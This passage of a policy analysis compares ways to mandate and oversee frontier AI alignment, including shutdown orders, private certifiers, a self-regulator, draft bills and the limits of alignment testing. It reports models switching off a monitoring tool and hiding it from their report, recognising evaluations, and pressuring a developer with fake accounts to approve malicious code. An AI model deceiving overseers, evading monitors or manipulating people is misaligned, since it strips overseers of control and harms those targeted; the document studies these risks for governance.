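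The 30-day limit is vague as well. De Mooy points out that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension, or what happens when they end. About 100 organisations had early access when she wrote in August, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Small companies and independent researchers are unlikely to have the influence to negotiate access.

A company that thinks the government is wrong has no clear way to appeal within the process. Anthropic might have challenged the June order in court, but a lawsuit could easily have outlasted the nineteen-day shutdown. Its case over the March label was still unresolved in late November. Critics therefore want formal roles for courts and Congress.

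The government also treated the two companies differently. Anthropic got an order and lost both models, while OpenAI got a request and could begin a limited launch. This may be because OpenAI cooperated and Anthropic had refused. If so, their treatment depended on their willingness to cooperate as well as on how dangerous their models were. Transformer argues that, given the government's feud with Anthropic, it is hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or out of dislike. The same discretion would let an administration favour its political allies.

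Customers had no warning either. A hospital or bank that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight, with no date for its return. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The Cairo Review suggests that such shutdowns could make Chinese open models more attractive abroad, because Washington can't shut them down as easily. If customers moved to those models, the US government would have less influence over the models they used.

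### What the government made the labs change

The June order shows that the US government can stop a release within hours, even without a law written for AI. It is much weaker evidence that the government can make a lab align a model. Officials were worried about people misusing Fable 5, and Anthropic satisfied them with a better filter against hacking requests, which does little to change the model's own goals.

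If officials had taken Northgate's model offline instead, they would have had to find out that its three-week method didn't work before they could demand the three-month one. Officials didn't have to make that kind of judgement in either the Fable or the GPT-5.6 episode.

The power to stop a release gives officials leverage. Anthropic made several promises while it was trying to get its models back, and OpenAI changed its plans without receiving an order. A government that cared about alignment could use the same pressure to demand more testing or a slower training schedule, but it would need enough expertise to know what to ask for. Stopping a release also doesn't affect models that only the lab's own staff use.

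The Pentagon, meanwhile, used its leverage to demand fewer limits on what Claude could do. Those limits concerned surveillance and weapons, so dropping them wouldn't necessarily make Claude less aligned. The department sees a model that refuses a lawful order as unreliable. But the dispute makes it risky to assume that a government in charge of implementing alignment would be more cautious than the labs, especially when a safeguard blocked something its armed forces wanted to do.

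## The case for dividing the job between several bodies

A lab may drop a safety promise to keep up with its rivals, as Anthropic did, and a government may punish a lab for keeping its limits, as the Pentagon did. Some people therefore want to divide the work, so that no single body sets the rules, trains the model and judges the result.

A division like this is tested when the bodies disagree. Suppose Calder, the leading lab in the earlier examples, is three weeks from finishing a model when an outside evaluator reports that the model deceives its overseers. In tests, it switched off a monitoring tool when it seemed to think nobody was watching, then left this out of its own report. Calder's engineers read the same logs and blame a badly worded instruction.

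If the evaluator is right, Calder is about to finish a dangerous model, but if Calder is right, the company could needlessly lose its lead by stopping. Under voluntary implementation, Calder would decide whether to stop, and the evaluator could at most publish its findings.

### Private certifiers with a government licence

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies to oversee AI developers. Each body would write its own safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year.

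Developers could choose whether to join. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits for damages if other people caused harm by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The labs would still build the models, and Ball lists alignment among the jobs for which only a developer can take primary responsibility.

One of Ball's arguments against a central regulator is that AI companies could capture it. He worries even more about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose business AI threatens and who could all lobby a single agency for rules that slow AI down. They might demand that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

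Ball also doubts that an agency would do the job well, because overseeing AI will probably require using AI, and governments adopt new technology slowly. Congress may not pay for the work either. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support, yet he describes it as underfunded and dependent on outdated computer systems. Competing private bodies could raise private money and try different methods.

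The lobbying argument is good against an agency with broad powers over AI, but weaker against one that deals only with catastrophic risks, since lawyers and doctors would have little to gain from lobbying it. Ball would keep his own commission narrow for much the same reason.

In the example, Calder's certifier could withdraw its certificate, but nobody could order Calder to stop. The threat of withdrawal would also be weakest in this kind of case, because Ball's legal protection covers misuse by other people. If the model escaped from Calder's computers and did damage, Calder would be liable with or without the certificate.

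Because the certificate belongs to the company, Calder would still lose its protection for every product it already sold. A court might also decide that Calder had been reckless if it ignored a written warning. But Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that labs will discount the threat of lawsuits over a catastrophe because they couldn't pay the damages.

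Ball sets no deadline for withdrawing a certificate and describes no appeal process. A developer that thought its certifier was wrong could presumably apply to another one. If the certifier wrongly sided with Calder, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence for negligence, though perhaps only after the harm had happened.

Certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. To prevent this, Ball proposes that when a certifier loses its licence, all its customers lose their protection, so a careful lab would avoid a certifier with careless customers. Thomas objects that this would work less well for the small certifiers Ball also wants for niche markets, where few other companies would suffer from one customer's lapse. Even the main certifiers might have only two or three frontier labs each, since there are only a handful of these labs. The commission might also hesitate to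 use a penalty that hurt innocent companies.

### A self-regulator with a federal supervisor

Thomas would rather have one private body that every frontier lab must join. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities brokers. The brokers fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Because Congress has authorised this arrangement, rival brokers can agree on standards without breaking competition law.

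The idea became popular in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis, the company's chief executive, called in July for a similar body for AI and hoped it could start work before the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called his proposal thoughtful, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version for the administration.

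But the administration's plan stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials had circulated a draft order to create the body. By October, Bessent was calling on the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes that the body's technical staff draft the rules, which would need approval from both its board and a federal supervisor built around the AI testing centre CAISI. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body's response was inadequate.

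Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. Thomas argues that such a board would be better protected from politics than any agency, because the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will but couldn't dismiss the board.

Every model, including those for a lab's internal use, would have to pass safety tests before anyone deployed it. Calder couldn't use its model until it passed, so nobody would need to issue an emergency order. Calder could probably still finish training the model, because the tests would restrict only deployment, but the body's staff could audit the training.

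If Calder contested the finding, the two sides would first try to settle. If they failed, a formal ruling would follow, which Calder could appeal to the body's board, then to the federal supervisor and finally to a federal court. Thomas gives no time limits, and the process could easily last longer than Calder's lead over its rivals. If the body wrongly let Calder go ahead, the supervisor could enforce the rules itself. Ball's system has no comparable way to overrule a certifier on a single model.

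Thomas expects labs to support strict enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinized. This would help keep the body active, but some of the people judging Calder would profit from delaying it. The independent majority would have to prevent rivals from abusing the process.

Hassabis's version would be weaker, at least initially. Labs would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so Calder could refuse. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's proposal with Amodei's preference for a federal agency that could block releases from the start.

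A self-regulator with perhaps a dozen members would give a few companies a lot of influence. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues advise against any new regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Thomas replies that the labs already have enormous influence through private lobbying, and that a public process would at least give outsiders a formal role. He also thinks a dozen labs would be easier to watch than the thousands of brokers among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid.

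The division may not last, either. The Cato Institute describes how gaps in the self-regulation of securities led Congress to expand the Securities and Exchange Commission's powers in 1975. The private bodies survived but lost much of their authority to the government. An AI self-regulator that missed a serious danger could lose its authority in the same way, leaving the country with the central regulator that Ball wanted to avoid.

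### One project for pretraining, many companies for the rest

The researcher Tom Davidson suggests dividing the work by stage. A single project would pretrain the most capable models and assess them for catastrophic risks. It could do later training only where those two jobs required it, such as turning a model into an agent for AI research. More than five companies would adapt the models, sell them and check that they were safe for particular uses.

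This would end the domestic race in pretraining, since only the project could increase the computing power used for it. It would also limit the project's power, because the project couldn't charge monopoly prices, sell AI services, or use its models and profits to influence politicians. Davidson is tentative about the idea and thinks it needs more work to see whether anyone could enforce such limits.

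Calder would now be one of the companies, and the disputed model would belong to the project. If the project's leaders agreed with the evaluator, they could stop work that day and keep the model from the companies. If they disagreed, it isn't clear who could overrule them. Davidson wants close monitoring of the project but doesn't say who would do the monitoring or what powers they would have.

If several of the companies examined a model before selling it, one might notice deception that the project had missed, and could refuse to sell it. But by then the project might have been using the model for AI research for months.

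A sufficiently powerful project could also ignore its monitors. It would have the most capable models in the country and, at first, all the evidence about whether they were safe. Its leaders could withhold some of that evidence, or persuade the government that obeying the monitors would let China win. A legal ban on other activities would protect the public only while someone could enforce it. A safety board with binding powers, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would help but would depend on the same evidence.

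The boundary between the stages is another weakness. Ball notes that reasoning models depend on large-scale training after pretraining, which is why many regulatory thresholds would have missed them. If the companies could do this kind of training freely, they might start racing again, and a model that was honest when it left the project could learn to deceive during further training at Calder.

### A temporary power to stop a model

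Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress would let labs keep building and give the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict their models. Officials would have to disclose their actions, which courts could review and Congress might be able to override. These limits would apply whichever law the government relied on. Anthropic's framework offers lawmakers some similar options for limiting an agency.

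Conner wants these checks because he doesn't trust any president with sole control over releases. He writes that under the current secret arrangements, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

He doesn't set out a timetable, but he cites the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. In the FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the dispute over Calder's model could go like this:

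1. Calder's licensed verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as Calder receives it. Calder normally gets a chance to respond or fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
3. Calder has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
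4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one.
5. Calder can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The government could therefore stop Calder within days, even in the middle of training, but reversing a mistake would take longer. Unless Calder had a constitutional claim, no court could review the provisional order before a final one replaced it, which might take more than six weeks. Until then, Calder could appeal only to the department that had stopped it. The shutdown of Fable 5 lasted nineteen days, so under these rules it could have ended before any judge considered whether it was justified.

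The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the order within three days, but the bill gives Congress no way to override it. A useful override would be difficult to add. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has generally had to pass a law to cancel an executive action, and the president can veto that law. Lawmakers could instead make an order expire unless Congress approved it, but then a dangerous model could be released because a divided Congress failed to act.

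The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might have prevented the June order against Anthropic, though officials could still try to get around it by giving a different reason.

Calder's verifier might not think an unfinished model that lied in a test posed an imminent danger, even though the bill lists a model evading its developer's control as one cause of catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

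The verifier would then have to use a slower procedure. If its earlier approval of Calder's safeguards no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. Calder would have seven days to answer, and the verifier would have seven more to judge the answer. The Commerce Department would have to receive the exchange within 21 days of Calder receiving the report. Calder would finish its model in three weeks, at about the same time the department received the exchange.

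The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would allow a quicker appeal. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to decide. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. But the order would stay in force during the department's review.

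### Delays and gaps between the bodies

| Design | Who could stop Calder's model | How soon | Who could reverse a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private certifiers | Nobody, though a certifier could withdraw legal protection | No deadline | No formal appeal; the commission could punish a negligent certifier |
| Thomas's self-regulator | The self-regulator, by refusing to pass the model | Before anyone used it | The board, the supervisor, then a federal court |
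| Davidson's pretraining project | The project | The same day, if its leaders agreed | Unclear |
| Temporary power, as in the FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Within days | The Secretary; a court after a final order |

Thomas's design is the safest for a case like Calder's, because the model stays out of use while people argue. It also causes the most needless delay if evaluators often raise false alarms, since each one would keep a harmless model off the market until somebody settled the dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials must decide to act before anything stops.

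Dividing the work also creates gaps. Homeland Security couldn't act on the evaluator's finding about Calder's model, because the AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a lab to report deception in a test designed to provoke it, so the Commerce Department might not learn of the finding unless the verifier considered it serious enough to pass on. Without these exclusions, labs would have a reason to avoid difficult tests, but such tests will often provide the best evidence of deception.

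The verifier might have reasons to stay quiet. Calder would have hired it and would probably be one of its few possible customers. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This immunity might encourage good organisations to take on frightening work, but the main penalty for being too lenient would then be losing the licence.

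Even a brave verifier could fail to get the model stopped. Calder could challenge an order from the Secretary by asking for a hearing, applying to have it lifted, and later going to court. But if the Secretary ignored the verifier's warning, the bill would give the verifier no way to appeal, and no other federal official could restrict the model on the same grounds.

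## What a rule can require when alignment is hard to measure

All the designs for stopping Calder's model assume that somebody can tell it is misaligned. In the example, an evaluator caught it switching off a monitoring tool. If the model had hidden its faults better, the certifier, the self-regulator and the Secretary of Commerce would all have seen good test results and probably let it through.

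Much of the disagreement about mandates is over whether outsiders can tell if a lab has aligned its model. If they can, a law can require alignment and punish labs that fall short. Otherwise, lawmakers have to require something easier to check and hope it leads to alignment.

### Naming the method or the result

If a legislature wrote Northgate's three-month alignment method into law, inspectors could check compliance fairly easily, because three months of extra training and a 30% larger compute bill would show up in logs and invoices. They wouldn't have to judge whether the finished model was honest, and Calder couldn't pass off the three-week version as the full method.

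But if Northgate's method stopped working on more capable models, every lab would still have to spend three months on it. A rule requiring monitoring could realistically have the same problem. Developers commonly use one AI model to watch another's actions and written reasoning, and a lawmaker might well want to require this. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

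A result rule might say that a model must deceive its overseers in fewer than one in 100,000 decisions. Suppose a model does so at exactly that rate, and a regulator checks 10,000 independent decisions. The chance of seeing no deception at all is

$$(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90.$$

The regulator would need about 300,000 test results, all free of deception, to be 95% confident that the true rate of deception was below the legal limit. Labs use their models on a much larger scale. Anthropic has analysed more than a billion decisions by its internal agents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A model at the legal limit would deceive its overseers about 10,000 times in a billion decisions.

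The regulator also has to choose the right thing to measure. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would score well on a test that counts refusals while failing people who need help. Anthropic also warns that scores can change with minor details, such as the order of answers in a multiple-choice test, so two honest testers could disagree about whether the same model had passed.

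More tests and better questions would help with these problems, but much less if the model behaved differently whenever it detected a test.

### Models that notice the test

By April 2026, the institute had found that some models could recognise its tests when asked. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, would try to sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated frontier lab. When prompted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 could both tell the simulation from real use, though without prompting Opus 4.5 showed less awareness of the test than Sonnet 4.5.

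The institute's December findings were more worrying. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of new models. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute had been tracking the properties that let a monitor catch an agent misbehaving. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

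The 96% figure is easy to overinterpret, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is or behaving any differently. And if it were just as suspicious of being tested during ordinary work, it couldn't limit its bad behaviour to times when nobody was testing it.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an Anthropic measure that is closer to what a regulator needs. An investigator looks for signs of test awareness inside the model, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness seems to have shaped a choice. In automated audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% of Opus 5.5's. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

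Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real situations. They took the real cases from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases but only 5% to 24% of the real ones. Many apparently misunderstood the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

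OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so a regulator could still use such a test to compare two models. A legal pass mark is harder to justify, because an error of up to 37 points could easily decide whether a model passed.

These models had no obvious reason to fool anyone about warnings. A model with goals of its own would have a reason to pass an alignment test. Redwood Research argues that if models are good enough at evading detection, nobody should expect current assessments to catch them. It suggests separately measuring evasion skills, such as noticing tests and controlling what the model writes in its visible reasoning. A regulator could then rely on an alignment test only for models that seemed unable to evade it. This is a sensible precaution, but it would leave the regulator without a usable test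 for the most capable models.

The British institute ran into these difficulties in July 2026. During one of its hacking tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

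Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that the scenario isn't real. If a law ignored all such behaviour, a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by citing a line of the model's reasoning that suggests this belief.

Later models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. Both have far more experience with such tests than a new regulator would. Under a result rule, the regulator would have to settle this disagreement before it could decide whether the newer models complied.

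### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. In it, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. METR published a review of that rating in October.

A review of this kind examines a company's argument as well as its models. For METR's earlier review in March, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other private material. METR then judged whether the evidence was adequate and the reasoning rigorous. For the October review, METR again saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

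METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

A law requiring only that the risk of catastrophe be low would probably have let Anthropic continue, whereas no one could have said confidently whether its models met a law requiring alignment. The first kind of law is more practical, but if the risk is judged low because a model's capabilities are limited, that judgment may not hold for the next model. METR was reviewing Anthropic's position as of July, and by the time it published, the company had already released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

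The review also shows why access matters, because the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR found a similar problem with the public information in its separate study of Anthropic's speed, for which it had about 11 weeks of internal data. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's conclusion that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

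Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the labs for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A mandate could extend such reviews to companies that would prefer not to take part.

### What computing thresholds still catch

The computing power used to train a model is much easier to measure than the model's alignment. Officials can count operations without a theory of the model's goals, and they can estimate the number before training starts. This makes computing power an attractive way to decide whom a law should cover, as long as the models that need the most of it are also the most dangerous.

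Kaplan's December essay casts doubt on this, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the essay. The trend is not entirely new, since Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less computing in pretraining than its predecessor.

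SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by moving computation from pretraining to later training. But the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model wouldn't apply to a model that stays below the threshold, however capable it is.

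The two laws still cover the largest labs, because one model above the compute threshold is enough to cover a lab, but they would miss a newcomer that reached the frontier with less computing. If the computing needed for a given level of capability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028.

Lowering the threshold would catch more models, including many harmless ones. The EU has a lower threshold and also lets the Commission designate a smaller model if it is capable enough. That is more flexible, but it requires officials to judge capability, which a computing threshold was meant to avoid.

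OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting pretraining loss instead. This measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better, and a cap would stop labs from pushing it below an agreed level. Kaplan replied by comparing the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
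|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable largely because of reinforcement learning. That training can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan also warns that a cap might push labs to rely on reinforcement learning even more, and that badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. A cap meant to slow AI down safely could therefore make AI harder to align.

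Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models' capabilities and of their ability to evade monitoring. But a capability threshold can be just as contentious. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the speed of the company's AI research. When it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed the model did not meet this threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that the best estimate of the speedup was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 repeated calculations, 32 gave at least 2.

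The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If a statute had contained the same number, the company and the regulator could have spent months arguing about a difference of 0.12.

A law could settle such arguments in advance by assigning the burden of proof. It might treat the threshold as crossed unless the developer could show with 95% confidence that it wasn't. Under that rule, Mythos 5.2 would have counted as crossing it, because the interval extends above 2. The rule would stop some models needlessly, and a developer might try to narrow the interval by choosing favorable data. But it would give labs a reason to improve their measurements, whereas requiring the regulator to prove danger gives them a reason to leave the matter vague.

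### How regulators could keep up

The British institute is one of the most experienced state testers in the world, and it still struggles to make its tests hard enough. It spent five months building and securing a simulated company network for a hacking test called Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours without human help. The test had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into any real company. But if a law had used the test to define its highest danger level, the regulator would have needed a new test immediately.

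The UK AI Security Institute also depends on the labs' goodwill. It can't approve or ban a model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, and it didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. Later in September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from the institute until US authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A legal right of access would protect a regulator from a lab's refusal, but a British law might not help much if the US government told an American company to refuse.

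Both Amodei and Thomas would give CAISI a larger role, but it relies on the labs in another way. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised it staff and computing power. This help may well improve CAISI's work, but a regulator that needs a company's engineers and chips to examine its model isn't in a strong position to contradict the company.

Laws are also slow. The European Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose models until a year after the rules took effect. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, but the law's audits don't begin until 2028. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about four months of the signing.

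The delay between passing a rule and applying it matters most when the rule specifies a test. OpenAI reports that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. If a legislature wrote today's best alignment test into a statute, the test could become useless before any company had to take it. The legislature could let an agency update the tests, but the agency would then need enough experts to keep building new ones.

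### What an imperfect rule can still do

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Neel Guha and colleagues, raises these doubts more generally. It argues that proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing often run into technical or institutional limits. A proposal may require something that nobody knows how to do, or give a job to an agency that lacks the expertise for it.

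If the law required proof of alignment, an agency that took the requirement literally would have to refuse every advanced model, which some people would welcome. An agency under pressure to approve models would probably accept weak evidence, and its approval might then give the public confidence that METR, for one, doesn't have.

Supporters of regulation can reply that a law doesn't have to measure alignment to be useful. Its requirements can cover facts that inspectors can check, such as what the lab did, what it let outsiders see and what went wrong.

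Anthropic has published some figures that a law could require from every lab. During one week in July 2026, it used 6% of its AI research computing for safety work. Its live monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the agent decisions it analysed. Neither number shows whether Claude is aligned. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss bad behaviour, and a company could raise its safety share by relabelling ordinary research. But if that share fell sharply just before a big release, a regulator would know to ask why.

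Access to a model's internals would let somebody check the answers. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this access to deal with models' awareness that they are being tested, including awareness they don't express in words. Without deeper access, it warns, governments may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control.

In November, Apollo and three other evaluators agreed terms with OpenAI. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.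 A law could give evaluators stronger rights without defining alignment.

Incidents are also useful evidence because they show what models do outside tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live data on how models behave, incident handling and repeated authorisation. A regulator could first allow a model into a few low-risk settings, then require a new decision before each expansion. This approach suits faults that appear in small ways before they become serious, but it would offer little protection against a model that behaved well until it had enough access to do irreversible harm.

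Determined companies could get around many of these duties. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, argues that the companies' culture needs attention as well as their rules. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees, and doubts that anyone can write rules that a company couldn't game if it tried. He still wants rules and laws too. That seems right, because a government can inspect a lab's records next month, while changing the lab's culture could take years.

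Northgate's three-week version would have met a rule that only required passing the existing tests. An evaluator with access to the training records would have seen the switch and could have asked why the lab had dropped nine weeks of alignment work. But if Northgate had used the full method and the method was flawed, the records would have shown no problem. Rules about process and access are therefore much better for catching a lab that skips alignment work than one that makes an honest mistake.

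A state project would face the same measurement problem. Its safety board would have full access to the models and records, and no company could invoke trade secrets. But a model that recognised a private lab's tests would probably recognise the government's too, as Mythos 5.2 apparently did in Britain. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could refuse to go ahead until the tests improved. If its members were unwilling to wait, they would have to approve the model on the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate.

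## Whether one failure can still ruin the plan

If several labs train frontier models, one careless lab may be enough to cause a disaster. A mandate should make each lab less likely to fail, but it also makes them all depend on the same rule. A state project leaves one developer to worry about, along with the people who control it. Simple arithmetic shows how much these differences matter, though the numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

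### Five labs, one rule or one project

Suppose that any one badly aligned frontier model is enough for disaster, and that five labs are building such models. Each lab has a 0.9 chance of aligning its models properly, and one lab's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that all five succeed is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

Each lab is fairly reliable, but together they leave a 41% chance of disaster.

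Now suppose that a mandate raises each lab's chance to 0.98, because no lab can skip the expensive work any more. The rule has a 0.9 chance of being sound, and if it is unsound, every lab fails. The chance of success is then

$$0.98^5 \times 0.9 \approx 0.81.$$

A state project would replace all five labs. Suppose it has a 0.85 chance of aligning its models, lower than any of the labs, perhaps because some of the best researchers refused to join. Suppose also that there is a 0.9 chance that nobody in charge misuses the models. That gives

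$$0.85 \times 0.9 \approx 0.77.$$

On these numbers, the mandate does slightly better than the state project, and both do much better than voluntary action. The project can be worse at alignment than every lab it replaces and still do better than voluntary action, because only one developer has to succeed.

These figures leave out developers outside the arrangement, such as foreign labs. If there is a 0.8 chance that none of them causes the disaster, the three results fall to 0.47, 0.65 and 0.61. The order stays the same as long as the outsiders behave the same in each case. But a national project might frighten China into racing harder. If that lowered the 0.8 to 0.6 for the project alone, its result would be 0.46, slightly below the 0.47 for voluntary action.

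The mandate's lead depends heavily on whether the rule is sound. If the chance that it is sound falls below about 0.65, the mandate does worse than leaving the labs alone. A captured regulator might write an unsound rule, or a legislature might require a method that later stops working.

This threshold depends on the assumption that an unsound rule is fatal. That could be true of a technique mandate, which might force labs to spend their time on the wrong method. If an unsound rule were merely useless, each lab would be back at 0.9, the mandate's overall result would be 0.87, and the mandate could never do worse than voluntary action. This is a good reason to prefer laws that add checks to a lab's own alignment work over laws that prescribe its methods.

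The 0.98 is probably too high, because inspectors are much better at catching skipped work than at catching honest mistakes. If skipped work caused only half of each lab's failures, a mandate that ended all the skipping would raise each lab to 0.95. The overall result would then be 0.70, and the rule would be worth having only if it had at least a 0.76 chance of being sound.

A developer might also notice that its alignment work was failing and stop before any disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a state project to measure how hard alignment is turning out to be, forecast whether it will succeed in time, and halt if it won't. If the project caught a third of its failures this way, its result would rise to 0.81, the same as the mandate's. Private labs could do the same, but they would lose their lead if they stopped.

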